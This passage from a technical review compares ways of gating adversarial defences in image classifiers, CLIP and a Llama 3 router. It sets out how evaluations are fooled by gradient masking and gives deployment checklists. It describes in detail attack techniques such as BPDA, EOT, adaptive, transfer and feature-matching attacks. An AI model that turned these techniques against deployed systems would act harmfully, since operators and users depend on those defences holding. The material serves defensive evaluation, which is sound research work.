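The first gate looks as robust as the robust model until the attacker can use the gate's gradients. Training on AutoAttack's gradient-based searches recovers nine points of robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy by three. Compared with the robust model alone, the last mixture gains 11.7 points of clean accuracy and loses 4.2 points of robust accuracy, which improves average accuracy unless attackers alter more than 74% of inputs. On CIFAR-10, where the robust model is already fairly accurate, clean accuracy rises by 6.6 points and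 robust accuracy falls by 10.4.

With stronger models, adaptive smoothing reached 85.21% clean and 38.72% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100. Its robust component is the leaderboard model with 75.22% clean accuracy, so the gate adds ten points of clean accuracy and loses about four points of robust accuracy. MixedNUTS uses the same robust component and reaches 83.08% clean and 41.80% AutoAttack accuracy. Adaptive smoothing has the higher average accuracy only if attackers alter fewer than 41% of inputs. On CIFAR-10 the two have almost the same clean accuracy, but MixedNUTS is 1.7 points more robust. The trained gate therefore has no clear advantage over MixedNUTS's transformation, which has four settings, and it may also fail against attacks it wasn't trained on.

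One safeguard is to set a lower limit on α. If α never falls below 0.6, the guarantee for a fixed mixture with that weight still applies, but the limit reduces how much clean accuracy the gate can recover.

### A gate that tests stability under noise

A gate can also add noise to an input and measure how much the model's response changes. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) studied this for the image encoder CLIP. They define drift as the distance between the embeddings of an image and a noisy copy of it.

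Under weak noise, the embeddings of attacked images drift slightly less than those of clean ones. An earlier defence called test-time counterattack uses this unusual stability to detect attacks. Malik and colleagues found that under stronger noise, attacked images instead drift much further than clean ones. They suggest that an attack pushes the embedding into a small, fragile region that only strong noise moves it out of, often back towards the embeddings of clean images.

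The gate adds uniform noise of up to 24/255 to each pixel and runs the defence if the drift exceeds 0.85. This test takes one more pass through the encoder. The counterattack changes the image by up to 4/255 to move its embedding as far as possible from where it started. Anchoring moves the embedding towards, and slightly beyond, the average embedding of ten noisy copies. The table shows average accuracy on eight datasets, with attacks limited to 4/255.

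| Defence | When it runs | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 76.1% | 0.01% |
| Counterattack | Always | 21.3% | 70.9% |
| Counterattack | Low drift under weak noise | 61.7% | 69.7% |
| Counterattack | High drift under strong noise | 73.2% | 69.6% |
| Anchoring | Always | 55.2% | 73.9% |
| Anchoring | High drift under strong noise | 72.9% | 72.6% |

The new gate kept the defence off for 90.34% of clean images, so by the earlier bound clean accuracy could fall by at most 9.7 points. With the counterattack, it fell by 2.9. Malik and colleagues chose the noise level and the threshold on the same eight datasets, which may favour their method a little. But the gains persisted on ImageNet and four of its variants. There, the average of clean and attacked accuracy rose from 56.1% to 66.2% with the counterattack and from 62.1% to 67.6% with anchoring.

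The results on attacked images apply only to an attacker who does not know about the defence. Malik and colleagues created every attacked image against the plain CLIP model before applying the gate. An attacker who knew the rule could look for an image that is both misclassified and stable under strong noise, for example by averaging gradients over many noisy copies. The experiments do not rule out such images. The drift signal also almost disappears in adversarially trained versions of CLIP, so the gate cannot show when those models' predictions are reliable.

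The four kinds of gate therefore face very different tests:

| Signal | Example | Extra work on most clean inputs | Attacker in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model's confidence | Confidence threshold | None | Sees only labels |
| Robust model's margin | MixedNUTS | One robust network | Full access to both models |
| Both models' features | Adaptive smoothing | A robust network and a gate | Full access, including the gate |
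| Stability under noise | Drift threshold | One more pass | Has the model but does not know the defence |

The gates that save the most computation have the weakest evidence behind them. Only the two gates that run a robust network on every input have passed a test relevant to attackers with full access.

### Choosing among several models

Dynamic ensemble selection extends the idea to a pool of models. For each input, the system ranks the models by how reliable they seem, often judged by their uncertainty, and combines only the predictions of the best few. This can raise clean accuracy if different models are good at different inputs.

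Under attack, choosing the most confident model can be worse than taking a majority vote. Suppose one standard model gives a wrong class 99% confidence, while two robust models give the right class 75% and 70%. The majority vote is correct, but the most confident model is wrong. The margins measured by Bai and colleagues suggest that this would happen often. A pool that selects by confidence should therefore contain only robust models, but then every model in it has already lost some clean accuracy.

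Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, trained a router to choose among three versions of the language model Llama 3 8B:

- One refuses a question if the entropy of its first output token is too high. Entropy is −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, which is zero for a certain prediction and grows as probability spreads over more options.
- One learned to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to its answers, and the probabilities of the two words give a certainty score.
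- One removes the strongest direction of variation from the model's internal representation, to limit the influence of patterns that attackers exploit.

The router is a small network that uses 31 features, including entropy, certainty, changes to the representation and agreement between the models. It either picks one model or computes a weighted average of all three. The attacks misspelled words or replaced them with synonyms. Picking one model usually gave higher accuracy than averaging, but accuracy was measured only on the questions that the system answered.

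When refusals counted as errors, the router that picks one model was clearly better than the third model alone only on the two common-sense datasets, where it refused less than 1% of clean questions. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the router was right on 95.10% of the clean questions it answered but refused 14.11%, so it answered 81.7% of all clean questions correctly. The third model refused nothing and scored 81.65%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, the router answered 68.5% of all clean questions correctly, against 79.26% for the third model.

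Under attack on FEVER, the router refused 81.11% of questions and answered 89.38% of the rest correctly, or about 17% of all questions. The third model alone answered 76.25% correctly. Refusal may be safer if a wrong answer does serious harm, but an attacker could then disable the service by altering harmless questions. The reported attack success rate, defined as the share of attacked inputs answered wrongly, is 13.23%, but the router's figures above imply about 2%.

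The router also receives the name of the dataset, which a deployed system would not have. Another input is described as the shift in meaning between the original and the altered question, but a deployed system never sees the original. If the experiments computed this feature as described, the router could have used it to tell which questions were under attack. Abouzaid and colleagues leave attacks on the whole system, including the router, to future work. Their results therefore give little support for language routing as a way to keep accuracy under attack.

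### Whether uncertainty is reliable under attack

An attacker can target a gate without changing the predicted class. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, distinguish two goals. An over-confidence attack lowers the model's uncertainty so that a doubtful input passes unchecked. An under-confidence attack raises it, which can overwhelm human reviewers or trigger the defence on every input. In Zimmer and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with noise, an attacker who pushed all ordinary images below the confidence threshold would lower accuracy from 94% to roughly the 82% measured with the defence always on.

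Ledda and colleagues measure a model's exposure by the range of entropy that an attacker can produce within the budget. Suppose a two-class model predicts 0.9 and 0.1 for an image, an entropy of 0.33. If attacks can move the top probability anywhere from 0.6 to 0.99, the entropy can range from 0.67 down to 0.06. If the gate's threshold lies between those values, the attacker can control whether the defence switches on. Ledda and colleagues argue, from theory and from tests of leaderboard models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, that adversarial training narrows this range even though it targets only classification errors. It makes models less confident overall, but also makes it harder for an attacker to raise or lower their uncertainty.

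A narrow range helps, but a gate also needs wrong predictions to look less certain than right ones. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested this by letting models reject inputs with high entropy. Their main measure, AUGRC, is the share of all inputs that a model accepts and gets wrong, averaged over every possible level of acceptance. It combines two things:

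AUGRC = e²/2 + e(1 − e)m,

where e is the error rate and m is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction looks more certain than a randomly chosen right one. Solving for m separates the ranking from the accuracy. The table does this for WideResNet-34-10s on CIFAR-10 with basic image augmentation. AWP is the same addition as in TRADES-AWP, and EV-AT is the method that Sournac and colleagues propose.

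| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | AUGRC under attack | m under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 51.63% | 12.32% | 2.5% |
| Adversarial training with AWP | 85.28% | 53.57% | 11.64% | 3.5% |
| TRADES | 84.53% | 52.92% | 12.82% | 7.0% |
| TRADES with AWP | 84.89% | 55.85% | 11.26% | 6.1% |
| EV-AT | 88.16% | 55.38% | 10.70% | 3.0% |

TRADES is more robust than ordinary adversarial training, but under attack its errors are almost three times as likely to look more certain than its correct answers. Its penalty affects the model's confidence on clean images, which may make easy and doubtful images harder to tell apart. The robust model with the highest AutoAttack accuracy is therefore not always the best one to place behind a gate.

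In EV-AT, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class, adds 1 to each amount, and divides by the total to get probabilities. Evidence of 8 and 0 for two classes gives 9/10 and 1/10, and evidence of 89 and 9 gives the same probabilities with ten times the total. Training penalises changes under attack in the logarithms of the amounts after 1 is added, which limits changes in both the probabilities and the total. Compared with TRADES with AWP, EV-AT gains 3.3 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.5 points of robust accuracy, so it reduces the accuracy cost even without a gate. But it ranks errors no better than ordinary adversarial training does.

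Even the better rankings leave many confident errors. With a different augmentation method, three strong existing models could accept only 18% to 26% of inputs under AutoAttack while keeping the risk of error at 5%. These results may be optimistic. AutoAttack searches for any error, whether or not the model is confident in it, and normally returns the unaltered image when it fails, so many of the correct answers probably come from clean images. Sournac and colleagues did not report an attack designed to get wrong answers past the rejection rule. Uncertainty from a robust model is useful evidence, but a threshold chosen without such an attack will probably admit more errors than expected.

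### Setting and monitoring a threshold

The threshold should come from measurements on the system that will run it. A workable procedure is:

1. Decide what attackers can do. If they can only query for labels, the standard model's confidence may be enough. If they may have the weights or a similar model, use a signal from a robust model.
2. Calibrate the model on clean validation inputs from the actual application. A threshold from CIFAR-10 has no special meaning elsewhere.
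3. At five to ten thresholds, record the share of clean inputs that trigger the defence and the clean accuracy of the whole system. Discard thresholds that cost more accuracy than the application can afford.
4. At each remaining threshold, attack the whole system, gate included. Run separate attacks that aim for a confident wrong answer and for needless activation of the defence.
5. Choose the threshold with the best average accuracy at the expected rate of attacks, allowing for the harm that each kind of error does. Confirm the result on inputs not used in the earlier steps.
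6. In operation, track how often the defence runs. If 10% of clean inputs normally trigger it, the share among 10,000 independent inputs has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so a rise above 11% calls for an investigation. The cause may be an attack or simply a new kind of input.
7. Track the rate for each account too. Decision-based attacks send thousands of queries near the boundary. An account with 60 activations in 200 queries, where 20 would be normal, deserves a closer look, although attackers can spread their queries over many accounts.
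8. Regularly have people label a random sample of inputs that did not trigger the defence, because confident wrong answers do not raise the activation rate. If 300 such inputs contain no successful attack, the true rate is probably below 1%.
9. Repeat the calibration and the attacks whenever the model, the defence or the source of the inputs changes.

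## Testing whether the improvement is real

A model can score well under attack because few adversarial images exist within the budget, or because the attack failed to find them. The second case can result from gradient masking, in which the gradient that guides PGD is zero, random or misleading. PGD then often ends at an image that the model still classifies correctly, so the measured robust accuracy is too high. The adversarial images still exist, and an attacker who uses a different search method can find them.

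Suppose a system rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Pixels at 100 and 101 both become 96, so the gradient is zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, which makes the system look robust to it. But an attacker allowed to add 8 can raise a pixel from 100 to 108, which rounds to 112, so the rounding turns a change of 8 into a change of 16.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Plain adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on it. The masking came from steps without a usable gradient, randomness, and long computations in which gradients vanish or explode. Many of the combined systems in this field have at least one of these features, such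 as a hard-threshold gate or added noise.

### Five checks in order

The first test is an attack on the complete system, from raw input to final answer, with the gate and any preprocessing switched on. If accuracy is lower than under an attack on one component, the earlier result depended on the attacker ignoring part of the defence. If accuracy is higher, as it was for the jointly trained mixture of experts on CIFAR-10, something is probably masking the gradient.

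The next step is to replace any operation that has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real system forwards but uses a smooth substitute for the operation when computing the gradient. If an operation g returns something close to its input, as rounding and noise removal do, the substitute can return its input unchanged. BPDA then approximates the gradient of f(g(x)) with the gradient of f at g(x). In the rounding example, the attacker computes the gradient at the rounded image and applies it to the original pixels.

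In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) used BPDA to attack a defence that corrects a network's internal values during each prediction. The defence had 34.5% accuracy at 2/255 on adversarial images made for the plain network. Attacking the full defence using PGD with BPDA cut this to 9.5%, and APGD with BPDA cut it to 5.6%. Most of the apparent robustness therefore came from the missing gradient.

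If the system makes random choices, average the gradient over many of them:

(1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(x, rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the i-th random draw. This is called expectation over transformation (EOT). A gradient from a single draw may work only for that draw. One defence adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, and its designers reported 69.71% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues averaged 200 draws at each step and measured 33.7%. If accuracy is still falling as n grows, n is too small.

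The fourth check uses transfer attacks and decision-based attacks, which need no gradient from the defended system. If either beats the gradient-based attack, or if random sampling within the budget finds adversarial images that the gradient-based attack missed, the gradients are misleading. Croce and colleagues tested a defence that alters each image to raise the model's confidence in whatever class it already predicts. These alterations leave the decision boundary almost unchanged, so they can't add real robustness. The reported robust accuracy was 79.2%, but a decision-based attack with 10,000 queries per image reduced it to 66.6%, the same as without the defence.

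By default, AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails. A transfer test using images generated against a robust model may therefore consist mostly of clean images and overstate robustness. Croce and colleagues found this problem in the evaluation of a defence that adds a stabilising layer to a TRADES model. The defence scored 60.9% on images transferred from AutoAttack but 52.2% on images from APGD, which returned altered images even when they had not fooled the original model. The TRADES model alone scored 53.9%.

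The final check is to raise the attack budget until accuracy collapses. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every pixel of every image the same mid-grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. If measured accuracy levels off well above that, the attack is failing. The cause may be gradient masking, or the attack's steps may be too few or too small to use the larger budget.

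### What earlier evaluations missed

A robustness figure can pass all of these checks and still be too high, though failing any one of them proves that it is. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation, compared with about a third in 2018. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used only known techniques to reduce the accuracy of all thirteen defences they examined to well below the reported figures. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack designed for another defence.

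The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced, and most were close to ordinary gradient descent with a better loss. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. For an attack on the drift gate for CLIP, the classification loss minus the drift is not consistent, because the attack could raise this value by reducing the drift of an image that the model still classifies correctly. Even a perfect search might therefore return a failed attack.

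Tramèr and colleagues often had more success against detectors with a different target: the internal features of an ordinary image from another class. They altered the attacked image until its features matched those of the ordinary image. A gate that accepts the ordinary image will then tend to accept the altered one, so this attack would be a natural test for any gate that uses internal features.

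Tramèr and colleagues also found that adding adversarial training does not fix a weak defence. Several such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training could not reliably find adversarial images for the combined system. No single attack worked on all thirteen defences, so they concluded that adaptive evaluation cannot be fully automated.

Croce and colleagues reached a similar result for nine test-time defences, which adjust the input or the network during each prediction. The table shows five of them on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

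| Test-time defence | Reported | Re-tested | Same model without it | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilising layer | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Raising confidence in the predicted class | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Noise removal with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Restoring structure found in natural images | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Making altered copies agree | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |

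The column for the model without the defence matters most because it shows that four of the nine defences made an already robust model less robust. Reporting only the defended accuracy would have hidden this. A user with that much computing time per prediction would do better to run a larger robust network.

### What a reliable detector would imply

Some gates refuse suspicious inputs instead of sending them to another model. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that detecting attacks is closely related to classifying attacked images correctly. A detector counts as robust on an image if it classifies the clean version correctly and, for every change within ε, either gives the right class or rejects the input. One can turn any such detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2 on at least as many images.

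Take a detector that is robust at 8/255, and let x′ be an altered image within 4/255 of the clean image x. The classifier works in two steps:

1. Run the detector on x′. If it gives a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects x′, search every image within 4/255 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and return its class.

The search must succeed, because the detector accepts the clean image, which is within 4/255 of x′. Any image the search finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the clean image. The detector never accepts a wrong class within that distance, so the answer is correct.

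The theorem provides a test of published claims. A detector's robust accuracy is at least

1 − (clean error + false alarms + missed attacks).

One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 5% clean error, 20% false alarms and 19% missed attacks at a Euclidean budget of 4. Subtracting these rates from 100% gives an implied robust accuracy of at least 56%. This result implies that a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2 exists, but the best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10%. The results for 12 of the 14 detectors in the survey implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed, and most had been tested only against fixed attacks.

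The same calculation works for a gate that switches on a defence, if each activation counts as a rejection. The drift gate for CLIP was active on 9.7% of clean images, and undefended CLIP misclassified 23.9%. With anchoring, the system classified 72.6% of attacked images correctly. Undefended CLIP got almost none of these right, so the gate missed at most 27.4% of attacked images. Subtracting these three rates from 100% gives a robust accuracy of at least 39% for the gated system at 4/255, which implies that a classifier could reach at least 39% at 2/255. LORE, which trains CLIP for that budget, reached 29.6%, although on a different group of datasets. The two results don't contradict each other, because the drift gate was tested against an attacker who did not know about it. Its accuracy will probably be much lower against one who does.

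A system such as MixedNUTS always returns a class, so it is already a classifier and the theorem isn't needed. Its robust accuracy can be compared with that of other classifiers at the full budget.

The theorem's main limit is that its classifier must search every image near x′, which is intractable for a neural network. The classifier is therefore unusable in practice, and an implausible detection claim could still be true. Tramèr argues that such a breakthrough is unlikely because data seems to limit robustness more than computation does, but this is a judgement and not part of the proof. The theorem also requires a distance measure under which the size of two combined changes is at most the sum of their separate sizes. The usual measure of a sticker's size, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not meet this requirement.

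Within these limits, a reject option may still let a model withstand perturbations up to twice as large at similar accuracy. Results for defences with proven robustness are close to this doubling. Tramèr cites a classifier with 39% proven robust accuracy at 4/255 and a detector with 37% at 8/255.

### Reading CA-AT's attack table

Xue and colleagues tested CA-AT, their method for reducing gradient conflict, at budgets up to 32/255, four times the budget used in training. These are some of the results for ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, either with CA-AT or with equal weights on the clean and adversarial losses. FGSM takes a single gradient step, and targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class.

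| Attack | Equal weights, 8/255 | Equal weights, 32/255 | CA-AT, 8/255 | CA-AT, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.03% | 38.77% | 74.42% | 70.33% |
| APGD | 39.96% | 15.89% | 63.01% | 44.55% |
| FGSM | 51.90% | 37.90% | 76.49% | 70.66% |
| Targeted FAB | 65.38% | 45.07% | 68.61% | 40.44% |

Quadrupling the perturbation budget lowers CA-AT's accuracy under PGD by only 4.1 points. Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 lost 24.7 points when its budget also quadrupled, from 2/255 to 8/255. At 32/255, APGD finds adversarial images that PGD misses for at least a quarter of the test set, so the PGD figure can't be close to the true robust accuracy. Even the APGD results look too high. CA-AT scored 55.55% at 16/255, while the much stronger classifier in Tramèr's comparison scored only 44% under the same type of attack at a smaller budget of 13/255.

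The attack settings may be part of the problem. In the full table, the results for MIFGSM, an iterative attack with momentum, are identical to the last digit at 24/255 and 32/255 for all four networks. Xue and colleagues used ten PGD steps of 2/255 in training. If MIFGSM used the same settings and started at the clean image, it could move a pixel by at most 20/255, so raising the limit from 24/255 to 32/255 would change nothing.

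The baseline results also show signs of a faulty test. For a ResNet-34 trained with equal weights, accuracy at 32/255 was 8.80% under FGSM but 54.43% under PGD. PGD takes many steps and FGSM takes only one, so PGD should be at least as strong. The slow decline is therefore not specific to CA-AT, and it doesn't establish that the method fails.

The preprint's other results are more informative. Switching APGD to a targeted attack with the DLR loss lowered the CA-AT ResNet-18's accuracy from 63.01% to 40.04% at 8/255, not far above its 35.17% under AutoAttack. The preprint gives neither figure for the equal-weights model, so it is unclear which model is more robust. Under targeted APGD with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, CA-AT reached 53.56% and equal weights 53.27%, which is almost the same. At a budget of 2, both fell to about 9%, as expected from a working attack.

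This suggests that CA-AT's large gain in robustness comes from testing with weak attacks. But if the two models also tied under AutoAttack at 8/255, CA-AT would reduce the loss of accuracy without making the model less robust. Settling the question requires AutoAttack results for both models, preferably over several training runs.

Xue and colleagues tested for gradient masking with Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Under this attack, CA-AT had 73.44% accuracy and equal weights had 68.08%. But a ResNet-18 with no defence had 70.30%, when a working attack should have reduced it to nearly zero, so the attack was too weak to rule out masking.

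The main text of the conference version does not establish whether the improvement is real. In it, Xue and colleagues report no AutoAttack results for these networks, and they leave black-box and optimisation-based attacks to an appendix.

### How MixedNUTS adapted AutoAttack

The designers of MixedNUTS faced an obvious masking problem. Small changes to the image usually leave the standard model's all-or-nothing output the same, so the gradient is zero. The transformation of the robust model's scores is also nearly flat in places. Bai and colleagues therefore built a smooth stand-in for the attack to follow:

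(1 − a) · g(x) + a · [0.9 · h(x) + 0.1 · h̃(x)],

where g(x) is the standard model's ordinary probabilities, h(x) and h̃(x) are the robust model's probabilities before and after the transformation, and a is a mixing weight chosen for the stand-in. The gradient-based attacks use the stand-in's gradients, but an attack counts as successful only if it fools the real system.

Bai and colleagues also measured how much the stand-in helped. On CIFAR-100, an attack that followed the transformed scores alone left 42.97% robust accuracy, and Square Attack found 12 adversarial images that the gradient-based attacks had missed. With the stand-in, robust accuracy was 41.80% and Square Attack found no more. The 1.17-point difference is 117 of the 10,000 test images, so the 12 that Square Attack found had revealed the masking but only a small part of its effect.

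They then tried a second method, which computes the attack's loss from the real system's output and uses the stand-in only for the gradient. It gave 41.91% on CIFAR-100, and its results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were also within 0.4 points of the first method's. This is much better evidence than CA-AT's table, because the attack targets the features most likely to cause masking and its two versions gave similar results. But the same team designed both the defence and the attacks, so independent tests are still valuable.

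### A checklist before deployment

1. Find the budget and what the attacker knows. If the attacker did not know about the gate or the preprocessing, treat the reported robust accuracy as an upper limit.
2. Use the lowest accuracy under any attack in the paper. If results for individual images are available, count an image as robust only if it withstands every attack.
3. Compare the baseline under the same attacks. For a test-time defence, the baseline is the same model with the defence switched off.
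4. Run each attack on a standard model. If accuracy stays well above zero at the usual budget, fix the attack first.
5. Plot accuracy against budget. Check that the number of steps times the step size is at least the budget, or twice the budget if the attack starts from a random point.
6. List every threshold, rounding step and random choice in the system. Look for a BPDA or EOT attack on each, and check that gradient-free attacks find nothing extra.
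7. For a detector, add up clean errors, false alarms and missed attacks. Compare the implied robust accuracy with that of the best classifiers at half the budget.
8. Ask somebody who did not build the system to design an attack on it, with full access to the code and weights.
9. Put the lowest robust accuracy from all these tests into the break-even formula. If the new system no longer beats the baseline at the expected rate of attacks, keep the baseline.
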